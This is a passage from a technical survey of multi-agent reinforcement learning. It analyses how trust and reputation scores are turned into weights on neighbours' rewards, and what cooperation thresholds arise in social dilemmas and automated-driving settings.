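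Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, use the same two rates in 20 simulated environments for training agents. Their published update omits reputation damage and dependence, and they describe reputation as a smoothed record of trust instead of a tally of violations. Trust takes about 60 steps to climb from 0.2 to nearly 1 under sustained cooperation, but about 15 to fall from 1 to nearly 0 under sustained defection. Agents therefore need to recognise the same partner over dozens of meetings, which is reasonable for business alliances but not for cars passing a ramp. Unlike in Trust-MARL, trust in the 2025 model scales a bonus for reciprocating, while the weight on the partner's payoff is fixed.

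### Trust in announced plans

Trust can also depend on whether neighbours keep to their plans, which avoids having to decide what counts as help. In the method that Renganathan, Mondal and Tsourdos (2025), in *Predictive & Trust-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, propose, each agent repeatedly announces its current state and its predicted states for the steps ahead. Agent i compares neighbour j's new announcement with the previous one, at every future step that both cover:

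T_ij = (1/(H − 1)) Σ_m β^m × [1 if |new_m − old_m| ≤ ε, otherwise 0]

H is the number of steps in each announcement, m is the number of steps from the present (from 0 to H − 2), and β gives slightly less weight to distant steps. The trust radius ε is the largest change that still counts as keeping to the plan. In the simulations, H is 15, β is 0.99 and ε is 3, so a perfectly consistent neighbour gets a trust value of about 0.94. Agent i then multiplies this value by the neighbour's average trust since the start, so that its longer record also counts.

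Almost all of these comparisons are between two announcements. Only the step m = 0 involves the neighbour's current state, which the neighbour itself reports. Suppose a vehicle driving at 30 m/s announces that it will slow by 1 m/s per step to make room. One step later it is still at 30 m/s and announces the same plan again. The new plan's speed at each time step is 1 m/s higher than the previous plan's speed for that step. This difference is well within the radius, so the vehicle can postpone slowing down indefinitely and keep full trust.

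A vehicle that makes room may lose trust. If it had announced a steady 30 m/s and now plans to slow by 1 m/s per step to 25 m/s, only the first four of the 14 comparisons fall within the radius. Its trust drops to 0.28 for that step, although it recovers if the vehicle keeps to the new plan. A vehicle that announces it will block the ramp, and does so, gets full trust throughout. The method therefore measures predictability, which is useful for avoiding collisions but is a poor basis for deciding whose rewards to share.

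The trust radius absorbs small errors. If each announced value has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, about 3% of comparisons with a consistent neighbour fail. With a standard deviation of 3, about half fail.

Renganathan and colleagues tested the method on 20 agents trying to agree on a value, with a quarter of them behaving randomly or stubbornly for part of the run. The group reached agreement in both cases. The other agents also lost trust in the stubborn ones, although the formula does not obviously explain why, since an agent that announces a fixed value and stays there is consistent. All the agents in this test had the same neighbours throughout and announced their plans. On the road, a vehicle's neighbours change, and human drivers do not announce their plans. The vehicle would have to predict their movements, and its prediction errors would look like drivers departing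 from their plans.

### Learning whom to trust by trial and error

An agent can also learn whom to trust without a rule for judging acts. Fung, Hailes and colleagues (2022) gave an early example in *Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*. They placed agents on a square grid and had them try to agree on the value 1. Unreliable agents always sent 0. At each step, every reliable agent picked a value at random from its own and those of the neighbours it trusted. It could then switch its trust in one neighbour on or off. Its reward was +1 if it and all its neighbours held the value 1, and −1 otherwise. Agents used Q-learning to learn when to switch, over 20,000 training episodes of 30 steps each.

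On grids of up to 100 agents, more of the reliable agents ended up with the correct value when they learned whom to trust than when they trusted everyone. But they distrusted many reliable neighbours, and mutual trust was rare. Fung and colleagues observe that agents often preferred their own values to their neighbours'. This can work well in the task, since an agent that starts with the correct value and ignores everyone will keep it. In a reward blend, however, an agent that trusts nobody would be selfish and lose the benefit of cooperating.

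The reward also makes it hard to identify the unreliable neighbour. An agent gets −1 if any of its neighbours holds the wrong value, and a reliable neighbour may have got that value from another agent. The Q-learner's only input is its current list of trusted neighbours, not the messages they send, so it learns which positions on the grid to avoid. This works because the unreliable agents stay in the same places throughout a run. If they swapped places with reliable ones, the agents would have to learn again. On a highway, where the neighbours keep changing, a learned trust rule would need their behaviour as input, which again requires some way of telling helpful acts from unhelpful ones.

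## How a trust value becomes a weight on others' rewards

A trust estimate affects training only through a rule that converts it into a cooperation weight λ_i. The rule sets how much trust a neighbour needs before its rewards count, and how fast their share grows as trust rises above that threshold.

### The ramp in Trust-MARL

Pan and colleagues use a straight line that starts at the trust threshold τ:

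λ_i = (T_ij − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the result is negative

They also cap the weight at 1, but trust never exceeds 1, so the cap has no effect. With their threshold of 0.4, the rule gives these weights:

| Trust T_ij | Cooperation weight λ_i | Most the vehicle would give up to raise one neighbour's reward by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.2 |
| 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
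| 0.8 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | no limit |

Trust in a new neighbour starts at 0.5, which gives a weight of 0.17. In the donation game with cost 1 and benefit 3, helping raises an agent's blended reward only when λ_i is above 1/4, which requires trust above 0.55. Two agents with Trust-MARL's settings would start that game with no incentive to help each other. A single helpful act, perhaps one tried at random during training, would raise the other agent's trust to 0.8 and its weight to 0.67, giving that agent an incentive to help in return.

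The weight may be too large at high trust. Once trust exceeds 0.7, the weight exceeds 0.5, and an agent may give up more than its neighbour gains. After two helpful acts, trust is 0.92 and the weight is 0.87. Ignoring jerk and headway, a vehicle would then slow down by 6 m/s to let its only neighbour drive 1 m/s faster. Halving the weight at every trust level would keep it at or below 0.5, but helping in the donation game would then require trust above 0.7.

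### What one unhelpful act does to the weight

With Trust-MARL's α of 0.6 and τ of 0.4, a neighbour gets zero weight if its latest act was unhelpful and at least 1/3 if it was helpful, regardless of its earlier acts. Pan and colleagues do not mention this, but it follows from their published parameters.

| Trust before the act | λ_i after a helpful act | λ_i after an unhelpful act |
|---|---|---|
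| 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A neighbour's long record of helping therefore makes a vehicle more generous towards it after the next helpful act, but one unhelpful act still removes the whole weight. In general, this happens whenever 1 − α is no larger than τ, and in Trust-MARL the two are equal. With α at 0.5, a fully trusted neighbour would keep a weight of 0.17 after one unhelpful act, and with α at 0.1 it would keep 0.83.

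A neighbour that helps at random 80% of the time has an average weight of about 0.69 at α = 0.6 and 0.67 at α = 0.1, so α hardly affects how much its rewards count overall. But the weight varies more at α = 0.6, where it is zero a fifth of the time and averages 0.87 otherwise. At α = 0.1 it mostly stays between 0.5 and 0.8. A learner with the larger α therefore gets very different rewards for the same driving, depending on what the neighbour last did.

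### Combining trust in several neighbours

The published formula computes one weight, λ_i, from trust in one neighbour, T_ij. Pan and colleagues do not say how to get a single weight when a vehicle has several neighbours. The vehicle could use its mean, lowest or highest trust in them, or it could give each neighbour a separate weight by applying the ramp to its trust in that neighbour and dividing the result by the number of neighbours.

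Suppose vehicle i trusts neighbours A and B at 0.9 each. B then defects until i's trust in B falls to 0.1, while A behaves as before. The table shows the weight of each vehicle's reward in the blended reward. C_i is Trust-MARL's trust-weighted average in every row except the last.

| Situation and rule | Own reward | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before B defects, any rule | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
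| After, mean trust (λ_i = 0.17) | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| After, lowest trust (λ_i = 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After, highest trust (λ_i = 0.83) | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| After, separate weights | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0 |

With the mean, A loses almost two thirds of its weight because of what B did. With the lowest trust, A loses all of it. Using the lowest trust would also make vehicles selfish in most dense traffic. If each of ten neighbours is independently below the threshold a fifth of the time, the weight is above zero only 11% of the time. The highest trust has the opposite fault, because A's weight nearly doubles and B still gets a share despite its record.

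Separate weights come closest to judging each neighbour on its own record. But B's lost share goes to vehicle i's own reward, so A's reward now counts 0.7 times as much as vehicle i's own, down from 2.5 times. A designer can avoid this by keeping the agent's own reward at a weight of 1 and adding each neighbour's reward with its own weight. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) includes a term like this, which multiplies a partner's payoff by trust in that partner and dependence on it. The term has no threshold, so at a trust of 0.1 the partner's payoff still gets a tenth of its full-trust weight.

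Pant and Yu use the same additive form, with fixed weights based on dependence. In their model of a joint venture between Samsung and Sony, Sony puts a weight of 0.86 on Samsung's payoff and Samsung puts 0.64 on Sony's, which correspond to cooperation weights of 0.46 and 0.39. The drawback of adding is that an agent becomes more altruistic with every partner it gains, as it does when the cooperative reward is a sum.

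In *Emergence of cooperation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the mean. Their 10,000 agents sit on a grid and use Q-learning to play a donation game with cost b and benefit 1 + b. Each agent has a public reputation from 0 to 1, which rises by a fixed step when the agent cooperates and falls by the same step when it defects. An agent's cooperation weight is the average reputation of its four neighbours, with no threshold, and its cooperative reward is the plain average of those neighbours' payoffs.

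The population could reach full cooperation up to b = 0.42. Close to this limit, cooperation first fell almost to zero and took about 100,000 steps to recover. Beyond it, cooperation collapsed abruptly. At b = 0.47, some runs ended in full defection and others at about 80% cooperation. The donation game with cost 1 and benefit 3 corresponds to b = 0.5, just past this region.

Cooperating costs an agent b and raises its neighbours' average payoff by (1 + b)/4. At b = 0.47, cooperating increases the agent's blended reward in the same round only if the average reputation around it is above 0.56. Reputations start at about 0.5 on average, so some neighbourhoods begin above this level and others below it. Cooperation then raises reputations further in the neighbourhoods above it, while defection lowers them in the others, which may explain why there are two outcomes.

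By the same calculation, a fixed weight of 0.6 would make cooperating worthwhile up to b = 0.6 without reputation. So a moderately high fixed weight should do better than a reputation-based one when all agents follow the same rule. The case for reputation is that agents surrounded by defectors stop putting weight on the defectors' payoffs.

### Switches, ramps and smooth curves

The simplest alternative to a ramp is a hard switch, which gives a neighbour no weight below the threshold and a fixed weight above it. Trust-MARL uses one in its separate lane-change module, where a vehicle plays a cooperative game with any neighbour it trusts at 0.4 or more. At a trust of exactly 0.4, the vehicle plays the cooperative game even though its reward gives the neighbour no weight.

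A switch is sensitive to small errors in trust near the threshold. If the threshold is 0.4 and trust varies between 0.39 and 0.41, a switch moves the weight on the neighbour's reward between 0 and 1, whereas Trust-MARL's ramp moves it only between 0 and 0.02. The ramp still magnifies errors, because its slope is 1/(1 − τ), where τ is the threshold. An error of 0.1 in trust changes the weight by 0.17 when τ is 0.4 but by 0.5 when τ is 0.8, so a higher threshold needs a more accurate trust estimate.

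A logistic curve has no corners, but it never reaches zero. For example, a curve centred on a trust of 0.7 with a steepness of 10 gives weights of 0.007, 0.05, 0.73 and 0.95 at trusts of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1. The small weight at low trust does little harm in the donation game, where helping requires a weight of 0.25. It could matter if a very small sacrifice by the agent gives a neighbour a large gain, because the agent would then keep helping a known defector.

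With Trust-MARL's own parameters, weights between 0 and 1/3 occur only for neighbours the vehicle has not yet judged. Once it has judged a neighbour, the weight is either 0 or at least 1/3. A gradual response to distrust would need a smaller α as well as a ramp.

The designer can also let the agents learn how to respond to trust. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026), each agent's policy takes its current assessments of the others as an input. The agents learn both how to assess others and how to act on those assessments, using only rewards from the environment. The designer doesn't have to choose a threshold or a slope, but the reward remains self-interested, so an agent learns to help only where helping eventually benefits it.

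### Weights set by an angle

Designs based on social value orientation set the balance with an angle φ:

R_i = cos φ · r_i + sin φ · C_i

At 0° the agent is selfish, and at 90° only its neighbours' rewards count. The two weights do not generally sum to 1. At 45°, for example, each is 0.71, for a total of 1.41. Dividing the weight on neighbours' rewards by the total gives the equivalent cooperation weight, sin φ / (cos φ + sin φ), which is 0.5 at 45° and 0.25 at about 18°.

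If the angle is fixed, the larger total only rescales the reward, which can affect how fast an agent learns but not which action is best. But if trust controls the angle, the scale changes during training. Suppose a vehicle and all its neighbours have rewards of −5. The ordinary blend is −5 at every cooperation weight, but the angular form gives −5 at 0° and −7.1 at 45°. Growing trust would lower the vehicle's reward even though nothing on the road had changed, so the vehicle might learn to avoid situations in which trust grows. Dividing by the sum of the weights would prevent this.

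The published results use fixed angles. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, trained agents on a two-player game called Coins. A player gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Agents at 0° never learned to leave the other player's coins alone, and the pair's total reward stayed around zero. Agents at 45° learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but they learned to avoid the other player's coins, and their total reward rose markedly. Taking one of those coins changes an agent's blended reward by cos φ − 2 sin φ, which is negative when φ is above about 27°, so 45° was well above the angle needed to discourage it.

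In *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022) apply an angle to automated vehicles among human drivers. They say that neither 0° nor 90° is best and tune the angle to a value in between. Their social term is a distance-weighted sum, so the same angle can produce a very different amount of altruism in their design than in Coins.

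An angle can also be negative, in which case the agent gains from others' losses. At −45°, for example, it would give up 1 unit of its own reward to reduce its neighbour's by 2. *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024) defines the angle from −180° to 180° but notes that −90° to 90° is usually enough, since an agent would rarely aim to reduce its own reward. Many designs exclude spite by using only angles from 0° to 90°, the range that *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* identifies as closest to earlier work on reward sharing. The merging controller in *RACE-SM* (2024) likewise uses a single quadrant of the circle.

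In Trust-MARL, only the cut-off at zero keeps the weight on a neighbour's reward from becoming negative. Without it, a trust of 0.2 would give a weight of −0.33, and a vehicle could increase its blended reward by slowing down a neighbour it distrusted. This threat might deter some defectors, but two vehicles that distrusted each other would both gain from harming each other. Each harmful act would lower trust further, and they would have little chance of rebuilding it.

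### Admitting only the most reputable neighbours

A trust value can also determine which neighbours influence an agent's reward without setting how much weight each one gets. *Reputation-Filtered Reward Reshaping* (Raissouni, Bekhti and colleagues, AAMAS 2025) ranks each agent's neighbours by reputation and uses only the top four. The agent keeps its own reward at full weight and adds the average of these neighbours' assessments.

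Each assessment is a temporal-difference error, the gap between how well a neighbour's latest step turned out and how well that neighbour had expected it to, rather than the neighbour's reward. A neighbour that does well every time, as expected, therefore contributes nothing. This differs from a blend, which would count that neighbour's high reward in full.

Reputation combines average trust, an exponential average of whether agents cooperated that starts at 0, with competency, defined as 1 divided by the temporal-difference error. Competency can easily outweigh trust, because an error of 0.01 gives a competency of 100 and an error of −0.01 gives −100, while trust never exceeds 1. Unless competency has a very small weight, a tiny change in the error can move a neighbour from the top of the ranking to the bottom. The filter also favours neighbours whose errors are small and positive, so the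 assessments it admits will often be close to zero.

Raissouni and colleagues tested the method on hunters that must surround prey on a grid while saving battery power. With 20 hunters and 19 prey on a 13 × 13 grid, it earned 78% more reward than independent Q-learners and 16% more than PED-DQN, an earlier method that uses peer evaluations without the reputation filter. In a test with 23 hunters and 22 prey, its highest number of prey captured was 96, compared with 90 for PED-DQN and 64 for the independent learners. Admitting four neighbours worked better than admitting two, six, eight or ten.

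The full method also gives hunters a bonus for staying near one another, which itself helps when several hunters must surround each prey. The method's overall gains therefore do not measure the effect of the reputation filter alone. That effect is clearer in a comparison of the method's parts, where hunters learned most slowly when they averaged assessments without the filter. Adding the filter improved their performance without the bonus for staying close.

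These experiments include no deliberately deceptive or free-riding hunters, so they show that filtering can reduce noise among agents trained in the same way, but not that it can keep out defectors. If all of an agent's neighbours are untrustworthy, a trust threshold would exclude them all, but ranking still admits the four highest-ranked. If the agent has four neighbours or fewer, ranking excludes nobody.

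## How much weight on others makes cooperation pay

A cooperation weight below a certain threshold has no effect on what an agent does. The threshold depends on how much reward an agent gives up by helping, how much others gain, and how many neighbours are in the average. It is easiest to work out when the weight λ is fixed and the same for every agent, and most experiments have measured it under those conditions.

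### The threshold with one neighbour

In the donation game with cost 1 and benefit 3, helping pays when λ is above 1/4, the point at which the partner's weighted gain, 3λ, equals the agent's weighted loss, 1 − λ. For any cost and benefit, the condition is

λ > cost / (cost + benefit)

The threshold weight for cooperation depends only on the ratio of benefit to cost. The weight must exceed 1/7 if the benefit is six times the cost, and 0.4 if it is 1.5 times the cost. The threshold is below 1/2 whenever the benefit exceeds the cost, so at λ = 0.5 an agent takes every action that raises the pair's total reward.

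In other social dilemmas, how much reward an agent gives up by cooperating depends on what its partner does. Willis and colleagues compare three games in which an agent receives 3 when its partner cooperates and can earn a bonus of 1. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gets the bonus by defecting. Both agents get it in the Stag Hunt if they act alike, and in Chicken if they act differently.

| Game | Own reward from cooperating, if partner cooperates | Own reward from cooperating, if partner defects | Weight needed if partner cooperates | Weight needed if partner defects |
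|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1 | −1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Stag Hunt | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Chicken | −1 | +1 | 1/3 | 0 |

For cooperation to be the better choice whatever the partner does, λ must exceed the higher of the two weights. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, use a weaker test, which requires only that the best outcome for the group be an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its action alone. The Stag Hunt passes this test with no weight on others. But two agents that expect each other to defect will keep defecting unless their weight on others exceeds 1/3.

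The threshold also depends on the form of the blend. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, blend the logarithms of rewards, because this favours outcomes in which nobody gets very little. With two agents, each maximises log r_i + w log r_j. They prove that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium once w reaches

log(r_DC / r_CC) / log(r_CC / r_CD)

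where r_DC is the reward for defecting against a cooperator, r_CC the reward for mutual cooperation, and r_CD the reward for cooperating with a defector. Logarithms need positive rewards, so suppose that every reward in the donation game is higher by 2. Then w must be at least log(5/4)/log(4/1) = 0.16, which is equivalent to a cooperation weight of 0.14.

The threshold of 0.14 is lower than 1/4, but it applies only when the partner cooperates. Against a defector, helping halves the agent's own reward from 2 to 1 and is worthwhile only above a cooperation weight of 0.43. Between 0.14 and 0.43, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, so the logarithm has turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. The thresholds also depend on the constant added to every reward. Raising it from 2 to 10 increases the lower threshold to 0.22, whereas the threshold of the ordinary blend would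 not change.

### What happens as the neighbourhood grows

Suppose an agent has k neighbours, and helping still costs 1 and produces a total benefit of 3. The benefit may go to one neighbour or be spread over all of them. Either way, the average C_i rises by only 3/k, so helping pays when 3λ/k > 1 − λ, or

λ > k / (3 + k)

If each neighbour gains 3, however, C_i rises by 3 and the threshold stays at 1/4.

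| Neighbours k | Threshold if the total benefit is 3 | Threshold if each neighbour gains 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.25 |

At every threshold in the middle column, a single neighbour's reward counts exactly one third as much as the agent's own. At that ratio, giving up 1 to provide 3 breaks even, whatever the value of k. The cooperation weight has to grow with k because the average spreads it over more neighbours.

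The middle column applies to a vehicle that brakes to let one other vehicle merge. With four equally trusted neighbours, the braking vehicle would need a weight above 0.57. In Trust-MARL, that weight corresponds to a trust of 0.74, compared with 0.55 for a single neighbour.

Apt and Schäfer find a similar contrast using the selfishness level, the smallest fraction of the group's total reward that each agent must add to its own for the best outcome to be an equilibrium. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where each cooperator loses 1 and gives 3 to every other agent, the selfishness level falls from 1/2 with two agents to 1/11 with five. Apt and Schäfer conclude that the dilemma becomes less acute as the group grows, but the cooperation weight is 1/4 in both cases. The selfishness level falls because the total includes more agents' rewards in a larger group, while the cooperation weight applies to an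 average, which does not grow with the number of agents.

In the public goods game, where n agents equally divide their total contributions multiplied by m, both measures rise with group size. Contributing 1 lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 − m/n and raises each other agent's payoff by m/n, so the threshold for λ is 1 − m/n. With m = 3, the threshold is 0.4 for five agents and 0.9 for thirty.

### The self-interest level

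Willis and colleagues ask how much of its own reward an agent can keep, rather than how much weight it must put on others. In what they call reward exchange, each of n agents keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level s* is the largest s at which cooperation is the best choice for every agent, whatever the others do.

An agent's reward after the exchange is the blended reward with λ = 1 − s and all other agents as neighbours. The smallest sufficient cooperation weight is therefore 1 − s*. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma above, s* is 3/4, where an agent is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. With three players and a benefit of 3 split between the other two, s* is 3/5, so the smallest sufficient weight is 0.40, which matches the threshold in the table.

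The self-interest level can never be below 1/n. At that share, every agent's reward after the exchange is the group average, which is equivalent to a team reward, and in a social dilemma cooperation always raises the average. An agent therefore never needs to put a total weight above (n − 1)/n on the other agents' rewards.

Sharing rewards equally with everyone is inefficient if an agent's actions affect only a few others. Willis and colleagues illustrate this with a ring of n agents, where each cooperator gives c to the next agent and each defector gains d. If the agents share equally with everyone, each can keep at most c/(c + d(n − 1)) of its own reward for cooperation to pay. If each agent shares only with the one whose cooperation benefits it, that limit rises to c/(c + d).

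For n = 7, c = 3 and d = 1, these shares are 0.33 and 0.75. In a blend, an agent would need a weight of 0.67 on others' rewards if it averaged over all six other agents, but only 0.25 if its neighbourhood contained only the agent it can help. Including bystanders in the neighbourhood can nearly triple the weight needed. This favours choosing neighbours by influence, as Tang and colleagues do, and keeping any distance limit tight.

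Leaving out agents that are only slightly affected does less harm. In another game that Willis and colleagues analyse, every agent on a ring affects every other, but the effect halves with each step. If agents share rewards with only their two neighbours, each can keep at least 0.43 of its own reward however large the ring is, even though this ignores half of the benefit an agent provides. With equal sharing, the fraction each can keep falls towards zero as the ring grows.

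The general case, in which agents may share any amount of reward with anyone, is called reward transfer. It can give different results from blending when one agent affects many others. In one example, a central agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with six others and must use the same action against all of them. It gains 6 by defecting and gives each of the others 3 by cooperating. Even under the best pattern of transfers, at least one agent can keep no more than 0.33 of its own reward, because each of the six needs a share of the central agent's reward and all these shares come out of the same total. Blending doesn't require agents to give up any reward, so all six can put a weight of 0.25 on the central agent's reward, and only the central agent needs to put a weight of 0.67 on the others' rewards.

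### Games in which one threshold is not enough

In some games, the total reward is highest when a few agents defect. In an example from Willis and colleagues, three people choose whether to pay their taxes, and the government wastes money if all three pay. The total reward is 6 if everyone pays, 7 if two pay and 5 if only one does. If each person keeps 3/5 of their reward, all three outcomes with two payers are equilibria. However, when everyone keeps the same share, the rewards cannot determine who should be the non-payer. Unequal transfers can settle this if the group chooses the non-payer in advance, but then the agents who keep the least can keep only 3/11 of their rewards.

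In other games, one agent cannot help the group alone. Peysakhovich and Lerer tested a game in which five agents each choose an effort level. Each agent loses some reward for its own effort, while everyone's benefit depends on the lowest effort in the group. If all five are at the same low level, an agent that raises its effort loses more reward and benefits nobody. No weight on others below 1 makes this worthwhile. The agents coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial.

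Agents may also need different weights. Suppose one player's rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma are three times as large as the other's. When the player with the larger rewards defects, it gains 3 and its partner loses 3, so it needs a weight of 0.5 to cooperate. When the partner defects, it gains 1 and the first player loses 9, so a weight of 0.1 is enough. If both players share one weight, it has to be high enough for the first player. Dividing the larger rewards by three would bring both thresholds back to 1/4, but this assumes that the players' original rewards were not comparable. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) proposes corrected social incentives for such unequal games and reports that they help cooperative policies emerge.

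When agents can cooperate to different degrees, there may be several thresholds. Willis and colleagues give the example of a public fund that multiplies contributions by one factor up to a certain amount and by a smaller factor beyond it. With five agents and factors of 4 and 2, agents contribute up to that amount once λ exceeds 0.2, but contribute everything only when λ exceeds 0.6.

A strict threshold can also make a game look worse than it is. Apt and Schäfer study a commons in which each agent takes part of a resource, and its reward is the amount it takes multiplied by the fraction left unused. They prove that no finite selfishness level is enough to reach the best outcome. In the blend, this means that only a full team reward reaches it, because at any lower weight an agent gains by taking slightly more. But the loss from taking slightly more is small. With seven agents, a team reward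 corresponds to λ = 0.86, and the equilibrium in which all take equal amounts gives 44% of the best total at λ = 0, 78% at 0.6 and 93% at 0.75.

### Estimating the threshold by training agents

Willis and colleagues can calculate the best pattern of transfers for a one-shot game, but their program has to check every combination of actions. The program took 0.02 seconds for eight agents and 86 seconds for seventeen, and the time roughly tripled with each extra agent. At that rate, thirty agents would take more than four years. In a Markov game, agents choose among policies rather than two actions, so checking every combination is impossible. In *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*, Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024) took a first step towards extending Apt and Schäfer's measure to Markov games.

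In their 2025 study, Willis and colleagues estimated s* by training agents in three simulated environments:

- **Commons Harvest.** Seven agents pick apples, which grow back faster when more are left nearby. A patch that has been picked clean never recovers.
- **Clean Up.** Seven agents pick apples that grow only if someone cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing by itself.
- **Externality Mushrooms.** Five agents eat mushrooms, some of which reward the eater and others the whole group.

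Willis and colleagues trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method. They first trained them without reward sharing, adding one agent at a time, so that the agents started from selfish policies. This made the test deliberately hard. They then lowered in stages the share s that agents kept, training for 18 million time steps at each value, and repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds. Their estimate of s* is the largest share at which the group's total reward was not significantly lower than the best they measured.

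| Share kept s | Cooperation weight λ | Total reward, Commons Harvest | Total reward, Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.54 | 208 | – |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 0.71 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 0.78 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | 0.82 | – | 4,313 |

The estimated s* from these results is between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. The corresponding cooperation weights are 0.67 to 0.71 and 0.71 to 0.75, respectively, which are high but below the 0.86 that reproduces a team reward for seven agents.

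The evidence is clearer for Commons Harvest, where the total almost doubled between s = 0.33 and s = 0.29. In Clean Up, the estimate depends on the statistical cut-off. The result at s = 0.29 was worse than the best result (p = 0.06), but the difference counted as significant only because the cut-off was 0.1. At the more common cut-off of 0.05, the range for Clean Up would be the same as for Commons Harvest.

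Training continued from one value of s to the next, so agents at lower values had also trained for longer. Willis and colleagues therefore ran a separate test with agents that had learned only on their own. These agents did not learn to cooperate without sharing, but they did with s at the estimated level and, more slowly, with s slightly higher. These results suggest that the estimates show the weight needed to get agents out of selfish habits, and that agents without such habits may need less.

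In both environments, the agents in this test did best at the estimated s*, better than with a team reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that keeping more of its own reward makes it easier for an agent to learn which of its actions led to reward. But the agents still didn't reach the best possible cooperation. In Commons Harvest, a single agent working alone collected more apples than seven agents did together, even after the seven had learned to share.

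In Externality Mushrooms, sharing did not raise the total and slightly lowered it at low values of s. A red mushroom gives 1 to the eater, while a green one gives 2 divided among all five agents. Eating a mushroom also makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones gains later, when the others eat the new ones. Even a selfish agent therefore does better with green, and the agents had already learned this during the first stage, when Willis and colleagues added them one at a time. If only immediate rewards counted, choosing green over red would be worthwhile only when λ is above 0.6, because the eater gives up 0.6 and each of the others gains 0.4. The total was highest when one of the five defected, so the environment does not meet their definition of a social dilemma.

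*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested fixed reward exchange in nine environments, some of them new versions of the same games. It reports the weight on each other agent's reward divided by the weight on the agent's own, so 0 is selfish and 1 is a team reward. The table gives average returns in five of the nine environments.

| Environment | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
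| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

Coins provides a simple check on the threshold formula. With the payoffs that McKee and colleagues used, a player stops gaining from taking the other player's coin at a ratio of 1/2. The return at that ratio is within 2% of the return with a team reward, while at 0.25 it is little more than half the team-reward return.

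Agents in Clean Up did best at a ratio of 0.5, as did the seven agents in Willis and colleagues' study. The two studies agree less well on harvesting. Willis and colleagues found good results from a ratio of 0.4, whereas Guo and colleagues conclude that Harvest: Open requires a full team reward. That conclusion is fragile, because their threshold is 95% of the best return and a ratio of 0.75 reached 94%, a shortfall well within the variation between runs. The evidence for needing a full team reward is much stronger in Gift Refinement, where agents can give away tokens that become more valuable to the recipient. A ratio of 0.75 achieved only 68% of the team-reward return in that game.

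In Mushrooms, sharing raised the return from 232 to 415, although it had not helped in the similar environment of Willis and colleagues. The difference probably comes from training. Willis and colleagues found that PPO discovers the delayed benefit of green mushrooms only if agents first train in small groups. Sharing immediately rewards agents for helping the group, so it may have made up for a failure to learn rather than resolved a conflict of interest. A higher return with sharing therefore doesn't prove that a game is a social dilemma.

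### One altruist among selfish neighbours

In all of these experiments, every agent had the same weight. If only agent i has a high cooperation weight, its neighbour j still learns from r_j alone. Since λ_i does not appear in r_j, agent i's altruism can influence j only through i's actions. In a single round of the donation game, i's help raises j's reward by 3, but j still earns 1 more by defecting.

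Adding more altruists to the population does not change this. Willis and colleagues point out that the self-interest level stays the same if the game is repeated a known number of times. Nothing an agent does in the last round can affect later ones, so fully rational agents play it as they would a one-round game, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. A neighbour would have a selfish reason to help only if it expected its behaviour now to change how others treat it later.

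In other games, one agent's altruism does change its neighbours' incentive to cooperate, and can weaken it. In the Stag Hunt of the first table, j loses 1 by cooperating if i defects, but gains 1 if i cooperates. In Chicken, j gains by cooperating if i defects, but loses if i cooperates, so an agent known to be altruistic gives its neighbour a reason to defect.

Even in the Stag Hunt, the effect depends on who is connected to whom. Peysakhovich and Lerer had five agents play it on two networks, with each agent using one action against all its partners. Making only one agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group would hunt together when that agent was at the center of a star, but had little effect when everyone was connected to everyone. If hunting together gives 2, foraging gives 1 and hunting alone gives −1, an agent at the edge of the star should hunt as soon as the central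 agent does, because it has no other partner. In the fully connected group, an agent with one hunter among its four partners would average −0.25 by hunting, and at least three of the four would have to hunt before it did better than by foraging.

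## How trust-dependent weights treat defectors and free-riders

An agent with a fixed cooperation weight treats a neighbour the same way whatever the neighbour does, so a selfish neighbour has no reason to help. When the weight depends on trust, the neighbour's behaviour in one round affects how the agent treats it in the next.

### Two agents playing round after round

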